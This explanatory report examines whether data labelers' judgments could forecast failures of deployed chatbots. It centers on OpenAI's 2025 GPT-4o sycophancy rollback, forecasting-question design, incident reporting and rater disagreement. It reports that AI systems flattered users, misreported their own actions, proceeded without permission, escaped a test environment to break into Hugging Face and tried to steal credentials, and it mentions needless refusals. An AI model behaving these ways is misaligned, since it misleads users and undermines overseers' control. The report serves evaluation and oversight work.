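# Using data labelers' judgments to forecast failures of deployed AI models

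## Labelers, testers and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that build AI models pay large numbers of people, called labelers, to rate, compare, correct or write model outputs, usually through a contractor. Because labelers often read a model's answers before the public does, they may notice faults that later cause trouble. To forecast from their judgments, a company would ask many labelers, in a fixed format, how likely a particular failure is once the model is in public use. It would then pool their answers and compare them with what happened. No published trial appears to have done this from start to finish. In the best-documented case of people sensing a fault before a release, they were employees of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT.

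On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. OpenAI wrote in its first short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update aimed to make the model's default personality more intuitive. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on May 2, gives a fuller account. Staff watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this seeking of approval at the expense of honesty "sycophancy". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to soften the effect. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

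### What the testers noticed

OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which give a model prepared tasks before users get it. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It had also run A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new model with those of users given the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. Nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

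In the remaining check, an informal one that OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers inside the company spent time talking with each candidate model. They were testers, meaning employees or invited experts who try a model freely before release, whereas labelers work through assigned items. Some testers reported that the update "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, some worried more about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, but released it based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

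New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described a sharper warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, found the candidate version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

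The difference between the accounts matters for forecasting. If OpenAI's version is complete, the testers felt uneasy but could not tie the feeling to any particular harm, and better questions might have helped them say more. If the reporters' sources are right, the team had already named the fault, and the weak point was the decision to release the update. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), Erie Meyer, Stephanie Nguyen and two other former technologists at US federal agencies noted that OpenAI had not disclosed who approved the update, what threshold it had to meet, or what internal reports of sycophantic behavior existed.

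OpenAI explained how the measurements could have looked so good. In training, it scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test counted the same kind of click, so a fault that users liked would raise the model's score in both training and the test. The test therefore gave little independent protection against sycophancy. The model designers judged the model by the company's own idea of good behavior, which may be why they noticed a problem.

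The testers' impressions were only part of what OpenAI had to weigh. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Lambert (2025) estimated that the company had to check on the order of hundreds of signals before such a release. He argued that people in the field trust measurements over gut checks by training and temperament, and that when they have so many measurements, they easily come to think the set is complete. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks. But Lambert also pointed out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them. A company that held back every model that felt strange to somebody might release very little.

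OpenAI responded by promising to treat hallucination (the confident invention of facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on qualitative signals even when A/B results looked good. In September 2026 the company canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead without asking permission. So behavior can now stop a launch at OpenAI. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, however, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, pointed to two evaluations on which the model had done worse than its predecessor. It is therefore still unknown whether OpenAI would block a release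 because of testers' impressions when its metrics looked good.

People sometimes conclude too much about labelers from the April episode. The testers were in-house model designers who knew the Model Spec thoroughly, could take a conversation wherever they liked, and knew they were examining a candidate for launch. Contract labelers seldom have any of these advantages.

Measuring the testers' success rate would take more than one remembered warning, especially since people tend to remember the warnings that came true. It would require knowing how often the testers felt the same unease about updates that caused no trouble, and how often trouble came when they had felt none. It would also require the base rate, which is how often the outcome happens across comparable releases, regardless of any warning. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If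 the April update was one of the five, and the only one the company withdrew, the base rate of rollback was one in five. That figure is very rough because it rests on so few cases, and OpenAI has not published what its testers thought of the other four updates. The number of bad updates is also debatable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the version OpenAI restored, an update from late March, was sycophantic too, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates.

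### Labeling work in 2026

Labelers usually work with a model earlier than testers do, and at several stages. OpenAI says it takes a base model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals, and finally evaluates the finished candidate. Labelers can write the ideal answers, provide the judgments behind the reward signals, and grade the model's answers during evaluation.

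Much of this work now goes to people with professional training. Tara Milutis, in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), described how brokers such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 place programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists with AI companies. Mercor alone hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. The Chinese site 凤凰网 (2026) published a translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. The tasks those workers described fall roughly into five kinds, though one project may mix several.

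Comparing answers is the oldest of the five. Varsha Bansal of The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted the investigation in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater said she received a prompt, from either a user or a machine, and two sample responses. She chose the response that better fitted the guidelines, marked any violations, and checked whether each response was true and cited accurate sources. Other raters then judged the same case, and when the ratings differed, the raters met to agree on one.

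A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. Dzieza found some people writing rubrics, others grading the rubrics, and others using them to grade a chatbot's answers or to write an example answer that meets every criterion. The method spread because few professional tasks have an automatic test. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) explained that contractors' rubrics are used both to teach models and to evaluate their responses, and compared the work to designing a bar exam.

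Expert reviewers judge a model's work by the standards of their own field. Doctors, lawyers and engineers teach and grade models, and recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes journalists doing what amounts to editing, judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

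In adversarial testing, the worker succeeds when the model fails. Labelers call a request that the model fails at a stumper. Stumpers have become harder to write. A linguistics expert in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* could devise three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model could not do, but only one or two a week with its successor, GPT-5. He saw one kind of weakness shrink from one model to the next, which most labelers don't get to see.

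The newest kind of labeling work involves agents, models that do multi-step work with tools such as email and calendars. Dzieza reported that teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers at Mercor role-play an office. They receive email, calendar and chat accounts and produce a hundred or more documents around an invented business problem, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data center business. Another team then uses the documents to make a model fail while it works inside the simulated company, and writes new rubrics and exemplary answers based on the failures.

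The table shows when each kind of work most often happens between training and release, and how much of the model the worker sees.

| Kind of work | Usual place | What the worker sees | What usually stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Reward signals in training; measurement of existing products | Two answers to one prompt | How common such prompts are among users |
| Writing and applying rubrics | Training and evaluation | One task in depth, criterion by criterion | Habits of the model that show only across many tasks |
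| Expert review | Training and evaluation | Errors that a layperson would miss | The model's behavior outside the expert's field |
| Adversarial testing | A search for weaknesses, which then supply training material | Requests that defeat the current model | How often ordinary use would trigger the same failure |
| Checking agents' work | Simulated workplaces for training and testing | A long chain of actions, with files and messages | Real customers, real accounts and lasting consequences |

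Workers on all five kinds of work lack some of the same information. Projects carry code names, and managers call the AI company only "the client". Dzieza found that labelers could only guess whose model they were working on, and that their contracts forbade them to tell even colleagues if they found out. A rater told Bansal that her team didn't know where its work went or what it was for. Few workers stay with one model long enough to learn how it turned out. In a first-person essay that Longreads excerpted, the screenwriter Fowler counted seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, all of which ended abruptly.

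One exception is a labeler Dzieza interviewed and calls Katya, who spent a project grading what appeared to be real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of them people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. She could see how people used the product, which labelers can't do when they write questions to stump a model.

Labelers may also come to see a smaller share of the training. OpenAI told reporters that other models played a significant part in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If models do more of the supervising, forecasts from human labelers will rest on a narrower sample of the model's behavior.

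### A rating, a concern and a forecast

Companies receive labelers' judgments mostly as ratings. Labelers rate each answer according to a set of instructions, so a rating can differ from what the labeler privately thinks. Rachael Sawyer, who rates Google's products for GlobalLogic, told Bansal that responses that broke the rules one year were allowed the next. Under guidelines from April 2025, a model could repeat a user's slur without breaking the rules, as long as it had not introduced the slur itself. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed. A rater who follows such a guideline will pass an answer even if she expects it to cause an outcry, and her employer's records will show a pass.

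A concern is something that a worker volunteers, such as the OpenAI testers' feeling that the model was off, or a contract worker's letter to the US Congress in May 2023 about Google's chatbot Bard. Concerns can cover the whole model and matters for which no guideline exists. But they are hard to use because they come with no probability or deadline, and when a worker stays silent, the company can't tell whether she noticed a problem. Some surface only after a failure. In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, which puts a machine-written summary above its search results, and within weeks one summary had suggested putting glue on pizza. A GlobalLogic rater later told Bansal that people working on the model "weren't really that surprised". They may have expected such failures, but without a dated statement from before the launch, nobody can tell whether they did or only thought so afterwards.

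A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen within a set time. An OpenAI tester might have written on April 23, 2025, "There is a 30% chance that we will roll this update back within 14 days." Two weeks later, anyone could have checked whether the rollback had happened, and after enough such forecasts, they could have judged the tester's accuracy. Structured elicitation means asking many people the same defined question in a fixed format, so that their answers can be pooled and later scored.

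Forecasts are meant to serve as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest and helps to predict it. A lagging indicator reflects outcomes that have already happened, such as complaints after a release or a count of past rollbacks. OpenAI's A/B test met only the first condition for a leading indicator, because its results came before the full launch but were misleading. The testers' unease also came early and proved correct, but one case is too little to show that it helps to predict anything. The same measurement can lag for one model and lead for another. Grades on real conversations like those Katya read describe problems that users have already had, but they might still help to predict how the next version will behave.

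A company cannot forecast failures simply by averaging the ratings it already holds, because a forecast must account for several things that raters can ignore. Adversarial testers choose hard prompts, so the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. A fault such as sycophancy may be clearer across many answers than in any one, since a single warm reply can be appropriate. The model may also change after it is rated, either before or after release. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond over long conversations, researchers tested the same access point to a model twice, two months apart, and found its behavior completely reversed. A rollback also depends on things outside the model, including how loudly users complain and how the company responds.

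Labelers might be able to forecast such failures, but there are also reasons for doubt. They read far more of a model's output than most employees have time for. They also usually judge replies addressed to somebody else, which may matter for sycophancy in particular because they are not the ones being flattered. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. However, Meyer and colleagues, in the Georgetown Law brief, cite 2023 research by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in which models trained to imitate human preferences often favored well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. Evidently, rating other people's conversations does not fully prevent a bias toward sycophancy. Most labelers also do not know which model they are rating or when it will be released, so they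 may have little to offer beyond the ratings the company has already bought.

Labelers' forecasts of how a model will do after release are worth collecting only if they improve on the estimate a careful person could make from what the company already has when it decides whether to release the model. That includes its offline evaluations, A/B results, testers' impressions and the labelers' own ratings. The improvement is called the forecasts' incremental value. Nobody has published a direct test of it, so the evidence has to come from related areas: research on why raters disagree, prediction markets inside companies, the record of frontline warnings in other industries, and a few AI releases that outsiders know enough about to say what went wrong.

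## Defining the failure to be forecast

Before a company can collect forecasts from labelers, it has to decide exactly what they should forecast. "Will the new model be good?" is too vague. Suppose a labeler answers 80%, and after the release most users like the model but doctors complain about its medical advice. People could disagree about whether she was right, and nobody could score her forecast. Advice on asking better questions comes mainly from forecasting websites and companies that have tried prediction markets. None of it is about labelers in particular, but they would face the same problems.

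### Rules for writing a question

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test is a useful check on a forecasting question. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say for certain whether the event had happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting website, include an example that does not easily pass: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even somebody who saw everything the AI did might not know how to tell whether a goal came from its creators. Metaculus advises breaking such a question into several narrower ones. A question about a model release will usually pass if it specifies an event, a threshold, a data source, a deadline and a judge.

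The event is often harder to define than it looks. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, give the example of who will control the US Senate after an election. The answer can depend on the vice president's casting vote in a 50–50 split and on independents who side with a party. An arbitrary definition removes the ambiguity, but forecasters may then be predicting something nobody cares about. "Flattery" is just as hard to define. A model that opens with "Great question!" is flattering the user in some sense, but if graders count every such opening, the company will learn little about harm.

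The threshold matters because a model with millions of users will flatter, mislead or wrongly refuse somebody on its first day, so without a threshold the answer to whether it will fail would always be yes.

The data source has to exist when it is time to check it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, say that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. An expert who checked 100 questions written by their automated system annulled three, all because the data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. A company has more control over its own records, but it may delete old conversations for privacy reasons or cut the team that reads them, so the question should name a fallback.

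Yagudin and colleagues wrote that traders prefer questions that resolve soon. Labelers have another reason to prefer them, since few labelers stay on one project for long. But a very short deadline leaves out faults that take time to show.

Metaculus has its own administrators judge the outcome of a question and does not allow the person who wrote the question to settle it. At an AI company, the judge should not be a manager whose bonus or reputation depends on the release. Gil (2021) pointed out in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that a trusted judge can follow the spirit of a question when the wording fails. But forecasters may then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event.

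Gil calls a question misaligned if it is clear but about the wrong thing. Gil's example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the market resolved to "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. A question about whether an AI company will *announce* a problem with its model has the same weakness.

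Finally, Yagudin and colleagues advised companies to ask about matters that employees know something useful about and that managers are unsure how to handle. Labelers may know how often a model makes things up, but they have no special insight into whether it will make money.

### Five ways to measure a failure

The choice of data source largely determines what the forecasts will be about. A company has at least five candidates.

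| Measure | What it misses | How late it arrives | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Faults that the company patches, tolerates or never notices | Often within days | The managers who make the decision |
| Audited error rate in sampled conversations | Rare faults, and harm that happens after the conversation | Weeks | Whoever draws the sample, writes the grading rules or does the grading |
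| User complaints | Faults that users enjoy or can't detect | Hours or days | Users, the press, and the designers of the feedback buttons |
| Entries in incident databases | Anything that nobody reports publicly | Varies widely | Journalists, people who submit reports, and editors |
| Legally required reports | Most faults that cause no severe harm | Days for the authorities; the public may never see them | The company, which first judges whether the incident qualifies |

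Rollbacks are easy to verify, but they depend on managers as well as on the model. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. If that had been enough, OpenAI might not have rolled the model back, even though the model itself would have been just as faulty. A labeler who predicted the flattery would then have received a bad score despite being right about the model.

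Complaints arrive faster than any other measure, but they reveal some faults better than others. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, users may enjoy flattery, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a model isn't flattering them.

In an audit, graders read conversations that nobody complained about, so they can catch faults that users like. They will still usually miss rare ones. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Graders who wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 100 will report a fault rate of about 1% for a model that has no fault. Audits also take a lot of labor. At three minutes each, 10,000 conversations take 500 hours, whereas Metaculus normally rejects any question that its administrators would need more than about 15 minutes to settle.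 A company could have another model screen the conversations first, as long as people also checked some of those it passed.

In an audit of this kind, labelers who both make the forecasts and grade the conversations have a conflict of interest. Gil relays a story about a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a livestream and promised more if he deleted tweets. This lowered the count, and several traders made over $10,000. A labeler who had predicted a failure could make the forecast come true far more easily by grading harshly, so the forecasters and the graders should be different people.

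#### Incident databases in 2026

The AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) described in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, is growing. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Atherton (2026), writing for the database, counted 148 new entries from May through July 2026. Some concerned recent events, while others came from older reporting. The editors' research also produced clusters, such as a group of reports from Kosovo.

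These habits make the database a poor way to score a forecast about one model. An entry may appear long after the forecast's deadline, and press reports often don't identify the model. The number of entries can also rise because editors looked harder. Other collections exist, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, but not all of them count incidents independently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for instance, describes a tool that uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database.

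#### Reporting duties in 2026

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

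The definition is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026) noted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, though New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to CIO Dive.

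The European duty applies to "serious incidents" involving the most capable models. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The EU also plans a separate regime for "high-risk" AI systems, but its rules will not apply until December 2027 or 2028, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

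AI companies in the United States had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous incidents when Merken and Scarcella reviewed the law for Reuters in September (2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It also put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

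Even dramatic incidents can fall outside these reporting duties. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but LawAI found that the company had not reported an earlier incident, in which its agents flooded a software package registry and some tried to steal users' credentials.

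Flattery would trigger these duties only in extreme cases, for example if someone was seriously harmed and the company traced the harm to the model. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so an outsider couldn't use them to check a forecast. For everyday faults, a company is better off forecasting the result of an audit, and perhaps also whether the model will be rolled back.

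### Which failures labelers could foresee

There is no direct test, but labelers' working conditions suggest that the best candidates for forecasting are frequent faults that are visible in a single answer. A labeler who reads 500 answers will see about ten examples of a fault that occurs in 2% of them. If the fault occurs in one answer in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that she will never see it. A hundred such labelers would see about five cases in total, probably each seen by a different labeler, who might take it for a fluke. These figures assume that labelers' prompts resemble users' prompts, which is often untrue.

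Some failures emerge only over long conversations. For example, a model may agree with a user slightly more readily in each reply until it endorses a delusion, even though no single reply looks alarming. A labeler who sees only one exchange is unlikely to predict this.

Other faults come from the product around the model. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made flattery worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A labeler working through assigned prompts doesn't usually have months of history with the model. She may also be rating a version with only some of the planned changes. The changes in OpenAI's April update had each looked beneficial, so a labeler could have judged each one correctly and still missed their combined effect.

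Deliberate misuse is also hard to forecast. Adversarial testers may know that a model will help with a scam if the request is worded cleverly enough, but they don't see what determines whether criminals will find that wording or how many will use it.

Refusing harmless requests is probably the easiest failure for labelers to forecast, because it is visible in a single answer and recognizing it seldom takes special training. But labelers' instructions may reward caution, and a filter outside the model may block requests that the model would have answered.

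Labelers can also often foresee factual errors if they know the subject or have time to check sources. A tax lawyer who finds mistakes in one answer out of twelve can reasonably expect mistakes after release. But she can't foresee errors that occur because the law changes later, or because the finished product searches the web and finds an inaccurate page.

Some flattery, such as gushing praise or agreement with a plainly false claim, is visible in a single answer, but a gradual habit of telling a lonely user what he wants to hear is not. To learn about the gradual kind, the company needs people who talk to the model for weeks. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteer users try a model before launch.

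Forecasts of dangerous advice should separate common failures from rare ones. A pharmacist who rates answers to ordinary questions about medicines might well notice that a model often gets doses wrong. But she is unlikely to foresee the one conversation in a million in which it encourages a person in crisis to do something fatal. A company can't tolerate such advice even in 0.01% of conversations, so tests aimed directly at dangerous situations are more useful than an audit of everyday conversations.

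### A worked example

Imagine a company that is about to update its chatbot and worries that the new version flatters people. A manager drafts a question for the labelers: "Will the new version be too sycophantic?" It fails the clairvoyance test, because "too sycophantic" has no agreed meaning, and it has no data source, deadline or judge. The company repairs it as follows:

> Within 60 days of release, will an audit of 10,000 sampled conversations find flattery of false claims in more than 2%?

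A conversation counts as a failure if the model praises or endorses a factual claim by the user that graders, using an agreed set of reference works, find to be false. Politeness doesn't count, and neither does agreement within a story or a game. The answer is yes if more than 200 of the 10,000 conversations, or 2%, qualify. The 10,000 include conversations in which the user said nothing false, so if one user in ten makes a false claim, the model would have to endorse about a fifth of those claims to reach 2%.

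The auditors draw conversations at random from the first 30 days, using only those with the update as released. Without this restriction, a quick fix could hide a failure. Suppose the model flattered false claims in 6% of conversations for four days, until a new system prompt cut the rate to 1%. With equal traffic each day, the 30-day average would be about 1.7%, and the answer would be no. For the same reason, a rollback doesn't cancel the question, and the auditors use conversations from before it.

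Forecasts close the day before release, and an auditor from outside the product team announces the result by day 60. If the company changes the model before releasing it, perhaps because the forecasts were alarming, the question is void and the labelers make new forecasts for the revised version. Voiding the question is fair to the forecasters, but it removes some of the most useful warnings from the record.

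If 10% of the company's past updates failed this test under the same grading rules, the sensible forecast for the next update, with no other information, is 10%. A labeler who answers 10% has told the company nothing new, whereas one who answers 40% thinks this update is riskier than most. In practice, few companies have released enough updates to know this rate well.

Audit results close to 2% deserve some caution because of sampling error. If the true rate were exactly 2%, 19 out of 20 samples would give results between about 1.7% and 2.3%. A model with a true rate of 1.8% would have roughly one chance in 15 of failing. The company should record the measured percentage as well as the yes or no, so that it can tell a result slightly above 2% from one far above it.

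The manager also suggests a question closer to the decision she will face: "Will we have to withdraw the update because it flatters people?" The words "have to" and "because" make the answer depend on the company's motives, which people may dispute for years. The question also lacks a deadline and doesn't specify whether withdrawing the update from a few users would count. An engineer from outside the product team could settle a repaired version in minutes: "Within 60 days of release, will the deployment log show the previous version handling more than half of all conversations on any day after the rollout is complete?"

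The company could ask both questions. Gil suggests using several well-defined questions when no single one captures what matters, though each added question takes some of the forecasters' attention. Labelers who have read the model's answers are better placed to forecast the audit than the rollback.

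## What disagreement among raters reveals about a model

An AI company often already has several people's ratings of the same answers, so it can look for likely failures where those people disagreed, without first asking labelers for forecasts. If raters split over a chatbot's answers about medicine but not over its answers about cooking, the chatbot may be weaker on medicine, and users may run into trouble there after release. Several studies have found that models tend to make more mistakes on items that divide raters. There is much less evidence that this disagreement predicts problems for users after release. Most of the evidence comes from software that classifies online comments and from search engines, not from chatbots in public use.

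### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the share of dissent, which is the proportion of raters who depart from the majority. If two of three raters accept an answer and the third rejects it, the share of dissent is one third. Another measure, entropy, takes account of how the votes spread across the labels. If *p* is each label's share of the votes, the formula is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when all raters agree, about 0.92 for a two-to-one split, and 1 for an even split between two labels. For yes-or-no ratings, it ranks items in the same order as the share of dissent, so it adds little. It is more useful when raters have more than two labels. If five raters split 3–2 or 3–1–1, the share of dissent is 40% either way, but entropy is 0.97 for the 3–2 split and 1.37 for the 3–1–1 split.

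Both measures describe a single item. For a whole set of ratings, researchers usually report chance-corrected agreement, because even raters who guessed would sometimes agree. One common version is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

A recent dataset provides figures for an example. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist. Their votes fell as follows:

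| Raters who called the comment sexist | Share of comments | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 3 of 3 |
| One | 16.1% | 1 of 3 |
| Two | 18.1% | 1 of 3 |
| All three | 24.3% | 3 of 3 |

All pairs of raters agree on the unanimous comments, which make up 65.9% of the total, and a third of pairs agree on the rest, so observed agreement is about 77.3%. The raters chose "sexist" in about 41.7% of their judgments. Two people labeling at random at that rate would agree on "sexist" 17.4% of the time and on "not sexist" 34% of the time, so chance agreement is 51.4%. Kappa is (0.773 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514), or about 0.53, which means the raters' agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect.

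The correction for chance makes a large difference when a fault is rare. Imagine two raters who each flag 2% of a chatbot's answers as flattery and agree on 97% of all answers. They would agree on about 96% by chance, so kappa is only 0.23. Both raters flagged only one in seven of the answers that at least one of them flagged.

A company can't measure disagreement among its raters if it keeps only the final label. The GlobalLogic raters who had to meet and settle on one rating when they differed may have left no record of their disagreement. Unless somebody saved the original votes, a case they argued over for an hour looks the same as one they agreed on at once. *Assessor Opinions*, a slide from NIST, the US standards agency that runs public tests of search technology, argues against forcing raters to agree, partly because the users of a finished system won't care about the rating guidelines.

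### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because a rater was careless, the instructions were unclear, the item was ambiguous, or they hold different views. These causes have different implications for a forecast.

Carelessness is common among raters, and the company can learn little about the model from it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement, cites research in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Hiring more raters may not average all the mistakes away. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), a study of large-scale crowd labeling, found effects that fitted well-known physiological and cognitive factors rather than simple error. If fatigue or the order of the items pushes many raters in the same direction, they will appear to agree even though they are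 mistaken.

Companies can check raters for carelessness by including items with clear answers and by repeating old items. Bazaid and Zubiaga did both. Their raters got 98.3% of the clear items right on average, and gave the same label as before to 93.4% of 96 repeated comments. A rough calculation suggests that careless slips explain only a minority of the disagreements. A rater who slipped at random on 3.4% of comments would match her own earlier labels about 93.4% of the time. Three such raters with identical views would split on about 10% of comments, but the real raters split on 34%. The calculation is rough because 96 comments is a small sample and people probably slip more often on borderline cases.

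Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) generalize this reasoning in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They estimate how often a rating differs from the one the same person would give most often if asked many times, remove that amount of noise from the votes, and treat what remains as the raters' stable opinions.

Unclear instructions are a problem the company can fix. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple and Harvard, 2026) gives the example of a rule against "offensive language" that doesn't mention whether a text may quote such language to teach people about it. Raters can also misunderstand the task. When they see a user's request and a model's reply but give only one safety label, some may judge the reply and others the whole exchange. They will then disagree about a harmful request that was properly refused, even though the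 model did nothing wrong.

An item is ambiguous when careful people can read it in more than one way. For example, a user might ask whether 400 mg of a painkiller is safe without mentioning that the patient is a child. One rater assumes the patient is an adult and passes the model's answer, while another fails it because it doesn't include a question about the patient's age. This disagreement may well be relevant to deployment, since real users leave out the same details.

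Some disagreement remains even when the item and the rule are clear. One Moroccan rater called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% sexist, although all three raters did well on the clear items. Bazaid and Zubiaga think the raters may have had different thresholds for sexism. Users presumably differ too. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training on pooled preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target, even when researchers have taken care to recruit diverse raters.

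*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on the context, and some come from people who had no preference but had to choose. If two answers are almost equally good, a large split may mean only that the raters didn't care.

The causes of rater disagreement are hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between people's values, so an unclear instruction may hide a disagreement about values. Asking raters for their reasons takes time, and people often can't report them accurately. The researchers instead train a small, readable model to predict each rater's labels from which of 483 concepts appear in a text. These models matched more than 80% of the labels given by AI raters. The researchers then applied the method to human safety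 ratings to look for misread instructions and differences between demographic groups.

Data cleaning can also remove evidence of real disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels it treats as logically inconsistent and models only disagreements that leave the preferred answer the same. For example, one rater may call two answers "good" and "normal" while another calls them "good" and "bad". The filter makes sense if inconsistent labels are mistakes. But if two careful raters prefer opposite answers, a company that discards such conflicts will lose the cases that divide its users most sharply.

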